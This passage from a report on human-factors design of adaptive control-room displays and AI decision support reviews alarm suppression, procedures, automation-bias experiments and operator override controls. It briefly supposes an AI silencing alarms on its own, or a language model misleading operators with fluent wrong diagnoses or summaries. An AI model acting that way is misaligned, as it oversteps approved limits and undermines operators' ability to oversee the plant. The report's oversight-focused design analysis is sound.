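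The risk is that the operator cannot tell whether a silent alarm is healthy, suppressed or broken. This ambiguity, which hidden readings also create, is most dangerous when the plant changes state. Suppose the operator restarts the separator, but a stuck signal makes the alarm system treat it as still shut down, so the ten-minute limit never starts. The liquid outlet valve has also failed to open. The low-outflow alarm would normally sound within seconds, but the system is suppressing it. If the level starts at 50 per cent and rises by one point a minute, the next warning is the high-level alarm 20 minutes later, when most of the time available before the trip has passed.

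ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 distinguish three kinds of suppression, so that each has its own controls.

| Kind | Who or what silences the alarm | How it ends | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelving | The operator, for a nuisance alarm | Automatically, after a time limit | A low-flow alarm that keeps switching on and off |
| Suppression by design | Rules that engineers approved in advance | When the plant changes state | The pump alarm after a trip |
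| Out of service | Staff with authorisation, usually for maintenance | When someone returns the alarm to service | The alarm on a level sensor under repair |

Under both standards, operators must be able to call up a list of the alarms in each category. Plants must also keep records, document and test the suppression rules, and control changes to them. Alarms that matter most for safety can belong to a special class with stricter rules.

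These safeguards show suppressed alarms to anyone who opens the list, but operators may not open it during an upset. A small mark beside the reading on the process graphic, such as a crossed-out bell, would help more. The safeguards are less useful for broken alarms, because a sensor stuck at a plausible value appears on no list until someone tests it. The hatched bar suggested earlier for stale data could also mark the sensor faults that the system can detect.

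AI could help find alarms to suppress by searching old records for alarms that always follow other alarms. This is sensible if engineers review the results, but risky if the AI silences alarms by itself. If a low-inflow alarm followed each of the last 50 trips, a model could classify it as redundant. On the 51st trip, its absence may mean that the inlet valve has stuck. The records contain no example of this failure, so an engineer has to anticipate it and write an alarm that sounds if inflow is not low after a trip.

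### Procedures that follow the plant

A procedure for restarting the separator might include this step: "Check that the vessel pressure is above 8 bar. If not, go to step 12." IEEE 1786, a standard for nuclear plants, sorts computer-based procedures into three types. *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) describes the three types and reviews experience with them.

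| Type | What the system does | The pressure step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Displays the text, often with links and a marker for the current step | The operator looks up the pressure and decides. |
| 2 | Adds live readings and works out whether the conditions are met | The screen shows 9.4 bar and marks the step as satisfied. |
| 3 | Can also send commands to the plant and carry out several steps in a row | The system checks the pressure, opens the inlet valve and moves on. |

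An adaptive procedure is a procedure of the third type that also adjusts to circumstances, for example by handing a step back to the operator when something unexpected happens. All three types spare operators some searching. The second and third also take over part of the checking, so a wrong reading can lead to an incorrect tick.

France's four N4 reactors, which started up in the late 1990s, have a system that selects the emergency procedure based on the state of the plant. Crews had trouble understanding its logic. In an incident at the Civaux 1 reactor in May 1998, the operators decided on actions that the current procedure did not call for, and working outside the system slowed them down. Operators also tended to accept the system's recommendations when they were in doubt.

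Fernandes and colleagues also describe a 2018 simulator study by Taylor and colleagues of the procedure system for the AP1000, a newer reactor design. The researchers made parts of the system fail, including its automatic evaluation of steps. The operators always double-checked the steps but still missed some of the wrong indications. Errors were especially hard to detect when the system wrongly showed what the operators expected to see. The result is sobering because operator checking is the usual answer to worries about automated advice.

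Operators of Nordic nuclear plants have long used automatic sequences, typically with 50 to 70 small steps, to start and stop the turbine. Hurlen and colleagues interviewed and tested 19 people from five control rooms, who described surprises when switching from manual to automatic operation and difficulty working out what remained to be done after an interruption. The automatic sequence also did not always match the written procedures after they changed. An adaptive procedure would pass control between the operator and the automation more often, so these problems could become more common.

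Operators are sometimes right to depart from the procedure. In an earlier study at Halden, Massaiu and Holmgren watched crews deal with complex emergencies and counted the actions they deliberately took outside the current step. Although a third of these actions did not turn out well, two-thirds had good consequences, which is a strong reason not to build a system that makes departures difficult.

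### The Halden prototype

Researchers at Halden have tested a simple adaptive procedure on a full nuclear simulator. It carried out most of a normal operating procedure automatically, showed an overview of the steps with live plant data, and could adapt to minor deviations. When a disturbance interfered, the procedure stopped and displayed what it had detected. *Impact of Adaptive Automation for Supporting Operation in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Bisio and Bloch, 2023) reports high acceptance and generally positive feedback.

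Fernandes and colleagues report that operators liked the automation for long, routine sequences but tended to take back control in critical ones. They valued the automatic stop, partly because the current step gave them context for diagnosing the disturbance. In the first round, each operator had the tool and a paper copy of the procedure. Most first checked the tool against the paper, then put the paper aside once the tool had behaved as expected. In the second round, operators learned the tool as a group and did not use the paper.

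The researchers' explanation is that trust grows faster when people experience the adaptive features early. This is possible, but the training had also changed, and they were not trying to measure trust. The operators who put the paper away may also have trusted the tool too soon. They gave up an independent check after a short run of good performance, much as the officers of the Royal Majesty had stopped checking a system that had always worked. The study used a normal procedure with small disturbances, so it doesn't show whether the operators would have noticed the tool going wrong.

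Halden's work on procedures continues with HELP, a computer-based procedure tool for small modular reactors, where operators may run several reactors from one control room. Rødsethol, McDonald and Eitrheim describe the tool and have tried it in a simulator study with licensed operators.

### An experiment with four kinds of support

The most useful experiment for process plants compared alarm formats, procedure formats and AI guidance in one simulated control room. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) divided 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, into four equal groups. After 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant and its procedures, the participants ran a simulated factory that makes formaldehyde from methanol. It had 80 alarms, including some deliberate nuisance alarms.

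| Group | Alarm list | Procedures | AI guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All alarms in white | Paper | No |
| 2 | Yellow, orange or red by priority | Paper | No |
| 3 | Yellow, orange or red by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Yellow, orange or red by priority | On screen | Yes |

All participants faced the same three faults in the same order. In the first, the automatic control of a tank's pressure failed, and participants had to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, so they had to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime. In the third, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms. Only a worker in the plant could repair the fault, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating until the end of an 18-minute run.

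The AI in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) combined a probabilistic model of the plant with reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error. It was not a language model. In the first fault, the probabilistic model detected that the nitrogen flow was too low for a valve under automatic control, and inferred that the control had failed. It compared possible actions and recommended a manual flow of between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. The reinforcement learning component then selected 5.6. This is a good way to divide the work, because that component could only fine-tune a value within limits set by a model that engineers can inspect.

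In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), a box on the support screen showed participants the predicted root cause even before the alarm, along with a short version of the procedure. Participants had to click an acknowledgement before they could follow this guidance.

#### Speed and success

Mietkiewicz and colleagues found that adding AI to on-screen procedures made participants start responding to faults much sooner. The table gives the average time from the fault until participants switched the affected control to manual, with and without the AI.

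| Fault | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pressure control | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| 2. Nitrogen supply | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
| 3. Cooling, with alarm flood | 190 seconds | 117 seconds |

The differences were statistically significant for the first two faults but not for the third. However, *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed the logs of 87 participants and found that how soon participants reacted did not help to predict whether they would fail. The number of alarms and the type of fault were much better predictors.

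They used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success. Nearly everyone succeeded with the first fault, so it is not in the table.

| Fault and model | White alarms, paper | Coloured alarms, paper | Coloured alarms, on screen | Coloured alarms, on screen, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, Bayesian network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| 2, logistic regression | 79% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
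| 3, Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| 3, logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

For the alarm flood, one model ranks AI as the best arrangement and another ranks it second worst. The logistic regression seems to have treated the group number as a quantity from 1 to 4, with a single coefficient. This assumes a steady trend from one group to the next, which makes it hard for the model to rank group 2 best. The Bayesian network assumes no such trend, so its ranking is more believable, but each group had only about 20 people. In direct comparisons of error rates between neighbouring groups, the only significant difference was that people with coloured alarms failed less often on the third fault than people with white ones.

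Colour-coding alarms by priority therefore has the strongest evidence in the hardest case, and it is also the simplest change. The coloured list still contained every alarm, so the experiment did not test suppression.

For the third fault, Mietkiewicz and colleagues report an average response time of 788 seconds without AI and 680 with it, and conclude that the AI group performed better overall. But Amazu and colleagues define response time for this fault as how long participants kept the situation under control, so a longer time is better. If both analyses used the same measure, the AI group did slightly worse on this fault, although the difference was not significant.

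#### Awareness, workload and behaviour

During each run, the researchers asked participants about the situation and scored the answers. The AI group scored significantly lower, and Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the guidance. The comparison was not quite fair, because people without AI had to say which alarm needed checking first and why, while people with AI had to say what the AI's suggestion was about. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) adds that the AI group sometimes got its first question in the second minute, while many others got theirs around the sixth. Lower awareness is plausible, but scores from different questions asked at different times are weak evidence for it. A questionnaire that participants filled in after each run showed no difference between the groups.

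Overall workload did not differ significantly either, though people with AI reported less frustration.

During the sessions, the researchers observed that several participants did not notice the AI's suggestion at first, and others skipped crucial steps while following it. Many preferred the on-screen procedures and turned to the AI only when time was short. Some tried to follow both at once, became confused when the two seemed to conflict, and then stopped using the AI. The AI's version left out the troubleshooting steps, so the two could look different even when they agreed. A designer could avoid this confusion by having the AI highlight steps in the full procedure instead of writing a second one beside it.

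During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to ignore the other alarms. This is a good argument for suppression, because people find it hard to ignore alarms that are still sounding, even when told to.

Amazu and colleagues recommend that plants hide the AI's suggestions at first and let operators ask for them. This would keep operators thinking for themselves, but they would lose much of the head start, which was the AI's clearest benefit. A compromise would be to show the evidence immediately, such as the unusually low nitrogen flow, and hold back the recommended action until operators ask.

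### When the advice is wrong

None of the three faults was designed to test what people do with bad advice. Psychologists have studied that question for decades as automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking other information. It leads to omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem because the system did not point it out, and commission errors, in which the operator follows a wrong recommendation.

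Much of the best evidence comes from a simulated life-support plant for a spacecraft. The plant keeps oxygen, pressure and other properties of the cabin air within limits, and participants find and repair faults such as leaks and stuck valves. It is simpler than a refinery, but diagnosing a fault from a few linked readings is similar work.

Lorenz and colleagues (2001) compared three levels of help with this plant. At the lowest, the computer provided a guide for finding faults. At the middle level, it gave a diagnosis and recommended a repair, which participants carried out themselves. At the highest, it also carried out the repair unless the participant objected. Participants generally diagnosed faults faster and more accurately with more help. When the aid failed completely in some trials, people at the middle level slowed down more than those at the highest level, whom the researchers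 had expected to suffer most. Those at the highest level had apparently used the time they saved on repairs to look at the plant's readings, so they understood the faults better.

Manzey and colleagues (2008) used the same kind of simulated plant and again found that aids improved performance as long as they worked. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, participants could have discovered the mistake by checking the readings, but they made commission errors in about half of the opportunities. Later experiments on the same simulated plant suggest three ways this happens. Some people do not check all the relevant readings, some see a reading that contradicts the advice and explain it away, and some look at the contradictory reading without taking it in. Making the reading easier to find would help only the first group.

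In those later experiments, people also had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated aid, unlike in the study by Lorenz and colleagues. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that with more automation, people did better in routine conditions and worse when the automation failed. The losses were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing the action. This favours displays that help operators see the problem over systems that recommend actions. On the separator, it is safer for the AI to show the pressure trend than to recommend a valve opening of 71 per cent.

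A hypothetical example shows why the trade-off is hard to notice. Suppose operators correctly diagnose 80 per cent of faults without help and 95 per cent when an aid gives them the right answer. When the aid is wrong, half of them follow it and the other half do as well as they would alone, so they diagnose 40 per cent of those faults correctly.

| Type of fault | How often the aid is right | Correct diagnoses with the aid | Correct diagnoses without it |
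|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 92% | 80% |
| Unfamiliar | 50% | 68% | 80% |

The aid has to be right about 73 per cent of the time to be worth having. As with adaptive layouts, good results in routine operation can hide the loss. Unaided operators would probably also do worse than 80 per cent on unfamiliar faults, which would make the aid look better, but operators who have used it for years may be out of practice at working without it.

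Training can reduce the problem. In another 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some participants experience failures of the aid during training, and these people later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. A plant could do the same on its training simulator by including some wrong recommendations without announcing which sessions contain them.

### Language models beside the operator

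Operators could use a language model to answer questions that an influence diagram or a fixed rule cannot, such as whether a similar upset has happened before and what ended it. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that such models could summarise and combine information while operators use a procedure. Vendors are also moving towards using language models, but the performance figures they publish mostly measure the software rather than how operators deal with wrong suggestions.

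A 2025 medical study tested that last point. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course in using AI, six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for those who received correct advice. Diagnosing written cases is very different from working in a control room, where operators can watch the process respond to what they do. But these doctors were professionals with relevant training, and that training did not protect them from the errors in the advice.

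The result is still relevant even though newer models are much better and make fewer mistakes, because the researchers wrote the mistakes themselves and were testing the doctors. Rarer mistakes may even be harder to catch, since operators will have less practice at catching them and less reason to look.

Language models can also explain a wrong answer fluently. Suppose the separator's level is rising because gas pressure has fallen and the outlet valve, already fully open, can no longer pass enough liquid. A model might write that the wells are sending a surge of liquid and the operator should wait for it to pass. Surges are common, so the explanation sounds right. An operator who accepts it may lose the ten minutes in which restoring the pressure would have prevented a trip.

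The advice would be easier to check if it came with readings that could prove it wrong. The panel could show the measured inflow and the vessel pressure beside the diagnosis "surge from the wells", with a note that a surge should raise the inflow and that low pressure would point to another cause. Engineers could write these tests in advance for the common diagnoses, so that the model does not select the evidence for its own diagnosis. The formaldehyde experiment also suggests a limit on recommended actions. The model could propose a step, but separate software would accept only steps from approved procedures and values within approved ranges.

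Alarm summaries need similar care. After the separator trips, a language model could replace eleven alarms with one sentence that is easier to read. But this would be a new way of suppressing alarms, without the approved rules or the list of silenced alarms that the standards require. If the inlet valve had stuck open and the summary left that out, the operator would read about a normal shutdown. A plant could let the model write the summary but keep the original alarms beside it, and use fixed rules to choose which ones to silence.

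## Who may change the display, and how the operator takes it back

An AI that fetches a trend or shortens an alarm list changes what the operator can see. Designers have to decide whether the AI needs permission first, and they have to give the operator a quick way to reverse a change that turns out badly.

### From asking to acting alone

The operator and the system can share authority over the display in five ways. The table applies each to the same change, opening the separator's pressure trend.

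| Who decides | What happens | Work for the operator | Risk of surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator asks | The operator presses a button, and the trend opens. | Has to think of the trend and call it up | Very low |
| The system offers | An icon blinks to show that the trend is ready. | Has to notice the icon, but can ignore it | Low |
| The system acts after consent | A message asks whether to open the trend. | Has to read and answer every proposal | Low, if the operator understood the proposal |
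| The system acts unless vetoed | A message announces that the trend will open in 15 seconds. | Has to respond only to object | High, if the operator is looking elsewhere |
| The system acts alone | The trend opens. | Nothing beforehand, but may have to work out what changed | Highest |

If the operator does nothing, the display stays as it is in the first three rows and changes in the last two. CODA, the air traffic assistant, requires consent in one mode and allows a veto in another.

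Operators have the most control when they ask for a view themselves, but only someone who already suspects a problem with the gas pressure will ask for the pressure trend. Designers can at least make the request easy. O'Hara and Higgins describe Playbook, an interface named after the set plays of sports teams. Operators pick a prepared play, in which people and automation have agreed roles, and adjust the details if they have time. In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues (2005), people supervising unmanned vehicles succeeded more often and finished sooner with Playbook than with an interface that had only one level of control, although the advantage shrank as the number of vehicles grew. A control room could similarly have a row of buttons for views such as "start-up" and "rising level".

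When the system makes an offer, the operator doesn't need to know what to ask for. For example, the system can use the blinking icon that O'Hara and Higgins suggest to offer an emergency procedure as soon as the plant meets its entry conditions. However, Maere and colleagues (2010), whom O'Hara and Higgins cite, found that frequent prompts added to workload and harmed performance, while infrequent ones left people short of information. Letting people control the rate helped.

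Experienced pilots prefer automation that cannot act without their consent, according to research by Olson and Sarter (also cited by O'Hara and Higgins). But consent protects operators only if they understand what they are agreeing to. In a 2001 experiment, Olson and Sarter gave airline pilots air traffic clearances that contained a hidden conflict. The pilots often missed it and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. An operator who has to approve changes 40 times a shift will probably stop reading the proposals. A proposal to change the display should therefore list what the change will remove as well as what it will add.

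A veto saves the operator from answering every proposal, but only an operator who sees the notice in time can use it. Suppose an operator with a dozen displays looks at the separator's once every two minutes, and a notice appears there at a random moment. The chance of seeing it is 12.5 per cent with a 15-second window and 50 per cent with a one-minute window. With the shorter window the system mostly acts alone, even though the log will record that nobody objected. The controllers who reviewed CODA were content with 10 to 15 seconds, but they watch the same traffic almost continuously. In a plant, the countdown should start only when the operator opens the display concerned, since nobody is there to benefit from the change before then.

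### What experiments have found

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a study for the US Army, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested what happens when people lose the right to refuse the system's changes. Twenty-four Army aviators, averaging about 2,590 flying hours each, did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel tanks. A computer model estimated their workload from the tasks in progress. When the estimate went too high, the system selected a task to automate, and when it went too low, the system selected one to hand back.

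With voluntary handoff, a switch changed colour to suggest a handoff, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handoff, the system made the change and the aviator could not reverse it. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds. Each aviator worked for ten minutes with each of the four combinations, and the researchers paused the simulation to ask questions. The table gives the average scores, where 1 is perfect.

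| | Voluntary, no panel | Voluntary, with panel | Forced, no panel | Forced, with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing current readings | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Understanding the situation | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Predicting what comes next | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Aviators understood the situation much better when they made the handoff decisions themselves. This is less surprising because one question was about which tasks the system had been running in the previous round, and people remember their own decisions better than a machine's. But configuration awareness requires exactly that kind of knowledge. The aviators were slightly worse at noticing current readings, perhaps because the suggestions took some of their attention. Voluntary handoff had no significant effect on overall workload, although having to decide was expected to increase it.

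Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handoff as the default, with forced changes only in emergencies, and their data support this. They also recommend hiding the panel during busy periods because they conclude it raised workload and harmed prediction. Their published averages appear to contradict this, since aviators predicted better and multitasked more efficiently with the panel. Until someone explains the contradiction, the experiment is a poor guide to how much a display should reveal. It also did not test a veto, because the forced condition had no override.

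In 2012 Sauer, Kao and Wastell trained 36 people for three hours on a highly automated simulated process plant, then tested them for four hours, partly in loud noise. One group set the level of automation themselves. For the second group, the system changed the level after certain events, and for the third, it changed the level in response to their performance. None of the three arrangements clearly led to better performance, but the people who set the level themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident.

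In a related experiment, 60 people chose how much automation to use either freely, after a prompt, or when the system required a choice. All three methods reduced the harmful effects of noise, partly because people chose more automation. So people under stress do sometimes ask for help, though noise is a milder problem than a flood of alarms.

These experiments changed who did the work and left the layout alone. In the Netherlands, van Doorn, Horváth and Rusák (2020), in *Effects of coherent, integrated, and context-dependent adaptable user interfaces*, tested changes to the display itself with professional waterway traffic operators. They compared three versions:

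- The plain version had six windows with consistent colours, buttons and data.
- The integrated version also combined the maps and linked the windows, so that clicking a vessel in one highlighted it in another.
- The context-dependent version added changes that operators had not requested. An extra map opened at the scene of an incident, alternative routes changed colour when the main route was blocked, and detailed forecasts appeared when traffic was heavy.

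Van Doorn and colleagues call the third version adaptable, although by the usual definition it is adaptive. The software made two of the changes, but a test leader secretly opened the extra map. Each operator handled incidents such as a collision or a fire in scenarios lasting about an hour. There are results from 18 operators for the first two versions, but from only 12 for the third because of simulator faults.

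Workload was low with all three versions and did not differ significantly. The third version's only confirmed advantage over the plain one was that operators answered skippers' questions about future conditions more accurately. But when the researchers paused the simulation and asked 14 questions, operators did worse on four of them with the third version than with the plain one, including those about the names and cargoes of the vessels in the incident. The integrated version, which changed nothing by itself, cut the typical time to contact the most important people from 485 seconds with the plain version to 331. The time with the third version was 384 seconds, which was not reliably different from the plain version's.

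Van Doorn and colleagues made dozens of comparisons and report no correction for multiple comparisons, so a few of these differences may be due to chance. Still, most of the benefit seems to have come from better links between fixed windows, which operators used when they wanted to. A plant could improve those links first, without any AI.

### When there is no time to ask

The main argument for letting the system act first is that overloaded operators search less for screens. O'Hara and Higgins describe a supporting experiment by Itoh and Inagaki (2014) with skilled drivers in a simulator. When a lane change threatened a collision, the system sounded an alert, stiffened the steering wheel, or took over the steering. Taking over worked best. Drivers found all three acceptable but rated the takeover lowest.

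Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) suggest that people accept a machine that does what they cannot do or have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. By that distinction, operators would probably accept a system that displays a pressure trend they had not thought to open, but would be much less pleased if it replaced a trend they were reading.

The driving result applies only partly to displays. On the separator, the safety system trips the unit at 85 per cent without anyone's permission, whatever is on the screen. Urgency can justify automatic action on the plant but rarely a rearrangement of the display, because a new layout helps only if the operator has time to read it.

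Researchers disagree about who should control the adaptation. O'Hara and Higgins quote principles by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), who would have adaptive systems ask permission or announce changes that the operator can override, at least at first, except for specific safety responses. Steinhauser and colleagues (2009) would let the system control the adaptation to save the operator work, while the operator keeps "control, or perceived control". O'Hara and Higgins doubt that automatic triggers are reliable enough for this yet. Perceived control is also a poor aim in a plant, because operators who only feel in control may find out during an upset that they are not.

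Designers can choose the level of authority separately for each kind of display change, based on what the operator would lose if the change were wrong.

| Change to the separator display | Authority | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a trend into an empty part of the reserved panel | The system may act alone. | A wrong choice costs only a glance. |
| Replace a trend already in the panel | The system acts unless vetoed, with the display open. | The operator may be using the old trend. |
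| Open a different display | The system offers. | It would cover the operator's current work. |
| Rearrange the permanent layout | Operators consent in advance, and training follows. | Everyone has to relearn the positions. |
| Hide or move a reading during operation | Nobody gives the system this authority. | The operator could misread the plant. |

This scheme shows an overloaded operator the pressure trend without being asked, which meets most of the case for system initiative. A nuclear plant might have to be stricter. O'Hara and Higgins reproduce the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) five guidelines for adaptive automation, which call for predefined roles, controls for changing the automation, notice of automatic changes with enough time to override them, an explanation of the trigger, and confirmation afterwards. If reviewers applied the notice guideline to displays, even a copied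 trend would need a short warning first.

### Five controls for taking the display back

Operators also need to be able to reverse changes and prevent new ones. Five controls let them do this in most situations. The last restores the fallback display, a fixed and familiar configuration. For the separator, this would be the ordinary Level 2 display, with the level, pressure and valve bars in their usual places and the reserved panel empty.

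| Control | What it does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Holds the layout while the readings keep updating | The operator thinks the readings have frozen too. |
| Undo | Reverses the last change to the layout | The system makes the same change again. |
| Pin | Keeps one item where it is | Pinned items fill the panel. |
| Switch off | Stops all adaptation until someone turns it on | The next operator does not know it is off. |
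| Restore | Brings back the fallback display in one action | The control fails along with the AI. |

If the operator uses undo to close the pressure trend at a level of 61 per cent, the condition that opened it is still true, so a simple program would reopen it within seconds. One of Miller and Funk's rules for adaptive systems is "Don't make the same mistake twice". Here, the system could wait to reopen the trend until the level has dropped below 56 per cent and risen past 60 again. The button should read "Undo layout" so that nobody presses it expecting the outlet valve to move.

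Restoring the display should not change who controls the plant either. If an AI were adjusting the separator's setpoint and Restore also handed that task back, an operator who only wanted a familiar screen would take it over without realising. Taking over the setpoint needs a separate command, and the status strip should keep showing who controls it. Restore should also leave approved alarm suppression in place. Otherwise, pressing it just after a trip would set off the ten alarms that the suppression rules had silenced.

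The Restore control belongs in the same place on every screen, or on a physical key, with no menu or confirmation step. Mosier and colleagues (2012), whose study O'Hara and Higgins describe, had professional pilots fly simulated flights with an easy and a clumsy interface to the same flight management system. The interface made no difference to situation awareness in routine situations, but the clumsy one impaired it when an unexpected task came up. A Restore command two menus down might likewise seem adequate until the first serious upset.

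The other controls need visible reminders. A frozen layout could show the words "LAYOUT HELD" beside a running clock, so the operator can see that the data are still live. If pinned trends fill all three slots in the panel, the strip should indicate that another trend is available. Otherwise, when no new trend appears, the operator may think the system has found nothing.

### Upsets, crews and shift changes

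Öberg's advice to adapt less when time is short doesn't specify what should happen to the layout then. One option is to withdraw the help. Operators of General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor can select from three levels of automation, but O'Hara and Higgins report that the system switches to manual when it detects an abnormal condition such as a reactor shutdown or turbine trip. This is predictable, but it gives the crew more work when they are already busy.

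In an experiment by Di Nocera and colleagues (2007), students played Tetris with or without a guide that projected where the falling block would land. The guide switched on or off on a schedule, and changes in either direction disrupted play. In the hardest version, players did better when the guide came on than when it went off. Tetris is very different from refinery work, but the result suggests that removing help during difficult work is worse than adding it.

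Holding the layout during an upset is therefore safer than resetting it. The system could still add a trend to an empty slot, but it would not replace or remove anything unless the operator asked. The rule should depend on the time left before a trip, not on the level alone. Suppose the hold starts when a trip is ten minutes away. If the level rises by one percentage point a minute, the hold starts at 75 per cent. At three points a minute, it starts at 55 per cent, before the level has reached the alarm.

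Operators can also surprise each other by changing a shared display. O'Hara and Higgins cite a warning from Sheridan and Parasuraman (2005) that one team member may change the configuration without the others knowing. On a large wall display, a change that helps one operator can remove something a colleague was watching. The simplest rule is to keep the wall display fixed, apart from one marked area that only the shift supervisor can change. That area should show who changed it and when.

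If one operator tells another at a separate desk to "watch the top trend", the first may mean the pressure while the second sees the level. Operators should refer to trends by name, and the system should let them open a colleague's exact configuration with one click.

At shift handover, the next operator inherits every pin, freeze and switched-off function. Clearing them all automatically would be a mistake, because the last operator may have pinned the gas pressure for a good reason. The handover screen could list each one with its time and purpose and let the new operator keep or clear it. The system also has to register the change of operator. If the outgoing operator stays logged in, an AI that adapts to individuals will adapt the display to the wrong person for the next 12 hours.

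### When the adaptive layer fails

Digital systems in nuclear plants do fail, and the failures can mislead operators. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, a December 2025 study, uses "degraded" for anything from a minor loss of function to complete failure. It reports that degradation is not uncommon and can cause reactor trips or unexpected equipment behaviour. Faulty sensors and monitoring reduce situation awareness, failed automation leaves operators with extra manual tasks, and communication delays can make their control actions unstable.

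The NRC study therefore calls it essential that operators can detect a failure and switch to a backup. Its guidelines entered the regulator's review guidance in July 2020, before today's language models existed. The study does not cover sabotage or cyberattacks. The problems it describes still apply to an adaptive display, which can fail in at least four ways.

| Failure | What the operator may see | How to detect it | What should happen |
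|---|---|---|---|
| The AI stops. | An empty panel | A signal that the AI sends every second goes missing. | The panel reads "AI UNAVAILABLE". |
| The panel freezes. | Old trends that look current | The copies no longer match the originals. | The panel clears and shows the fault. |
| The panel lags. | Readings that respond late | The times on the data fall behind the clock. | The panel clears and shows the delay. |
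| The AI misleads. | A plausible but wrong trend or comment | Often only by comparison with the fixed display | The operator switches the AI off and reports it. |

A lag is dangerous because it can lead the operator to overcorrect. Suppose the operator puts the outlet valve in manual and opens it from 50 to 60 per cent, but the flow reading is 30 seconds late. Nothing seems to happen, so the operator opens the valve to 70 per cent. By the time the first response appears, the flow is about 40 per cent above where it started. The operator then closes the valve too far because the reading is still late, and the level starts to swing.

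Software can catch the first three failures, but usually not the last. An AI that has connected the wrong sensor to a label will keep sending its signal every second, with live data and the correct time. The fixed display is then the operator's best check, provided it does not share the fault. It should run on separate software and take its readings directly from the control system. Otherwise both displays could show the same wrong value, as happened with the position estimates on the Royal Majesty.

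If the fixed display is always on the screen, losing the AI only empties the reserved panel. If the AI drew the whole display, the operator would have to switch to another screen, possibly during an upset. After the AI recovers, the panel should stay empty until the operator turns it back on, unlike the flight-director bars on Air France 447, which reappeared on their own.

Crews need to know in advance when to stop using a faulty system. The NRC study quotes a 2006 industry report that called for practical criteria on which backups to provide and when to switch to them. For a separator, one rule might be to switch the AI off whenever the panel and the fixed display differ for no known reason, without waiting to find out which is right.

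The fallback must also suit the number of people on shift. Honeywell expects AI to let each operator cover a larger area. If a plant used it to raise an operator's share from 12 Level 2 displays to 18, an AI failure would leave that operator with six more displays than before and no help finding the right one. The plant would need extra people on call, or a plan to reduce production until the AI is back.

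### Keeping the skill to work without it

Van Doorn and colleagues think their operators remembered less with the more helpful displays because they could look facts up on the screen. This is sensible while the screen is reliable, but it leaves operators with less information when the screen fails.

A temporary return to manual work may help operators notice when automation fails. In a study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), summarised by O'Hara and Higgins, people without professional training handled tracking and fuel tasks in a flight simulator while automation monitored the engines. Two groups took over the engine monitoring for a time, one on a fixed schedule and the other on the same schedule with a performance test added. A third group never took over. When the automation later failed, monitoring was about 66 per cent better after the manual period. An improvement of that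 size would, for example, raise detection from 30 failures in 100 to about 50.

O'Hara and Higgins found no other study that directly tested whether adaptive automation helps people deal with failures. The manual periods followed a schedule, so the benefit probably came from doing the task by hand rather than from well-chosen timing. The experiment does not show how often a professional operator would need such practice.

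Ryser (2003) provides some support from a setting closer to a refinery, a simulated methanol plant run by trainee operators. Those who trained with varying levels of automation understood the automation's role better than those who trained mainly by hand or mainly with high automation. NuScale, the reactor designer, planned to have its operators periodically do some normally automated tasks by hand.

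Operators can practise working without the AI by switching it off for an hour on a quiet shift and using the fallback display. This keeps the layout familiar but gives them little practice at diagnosing faults, so they also need simulated upsets in which the AI fails partway through.

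## Testing and approving an adaptive display

Simulating an upset in which the AI fails gives a crew practice and tests the display. Nuclear plants have tested control rooms with real crews for decades, and the NRC has detailed guidance on how to do this. Other process plants can use the same method, but it assumes that the display looks the same to every crew.

### How a control room passes its test

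*Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711, Revision 3)* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) divides the NRC's review of a control room into 12 elements, from studying experience at earlier plants to monitoring operators after start-up. The most demanding test is integrated system validation, in which crews work through scenarios on a simulator with the finished displays, alarms and procedures. In some scenarios, sensors, automation or communications fail.

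The NRC expects the plant to set a criterion for each performance measure and explain its basis. The four possible bases appear here with invented criteria for the separator.

| Basis | Example for a high-level alarm |
|---|---|
| Engineering requirement | The crew stops the level rising within 15 minutes, before the trip. |
| Benchmark | The crew does at least as well as crews using the plant's present display. |
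| Norm | The crew does at least as well as crews at several earlier plants. |
| Expert judgement | Experienced operators agree that the crew should find the cause within five minutes. |

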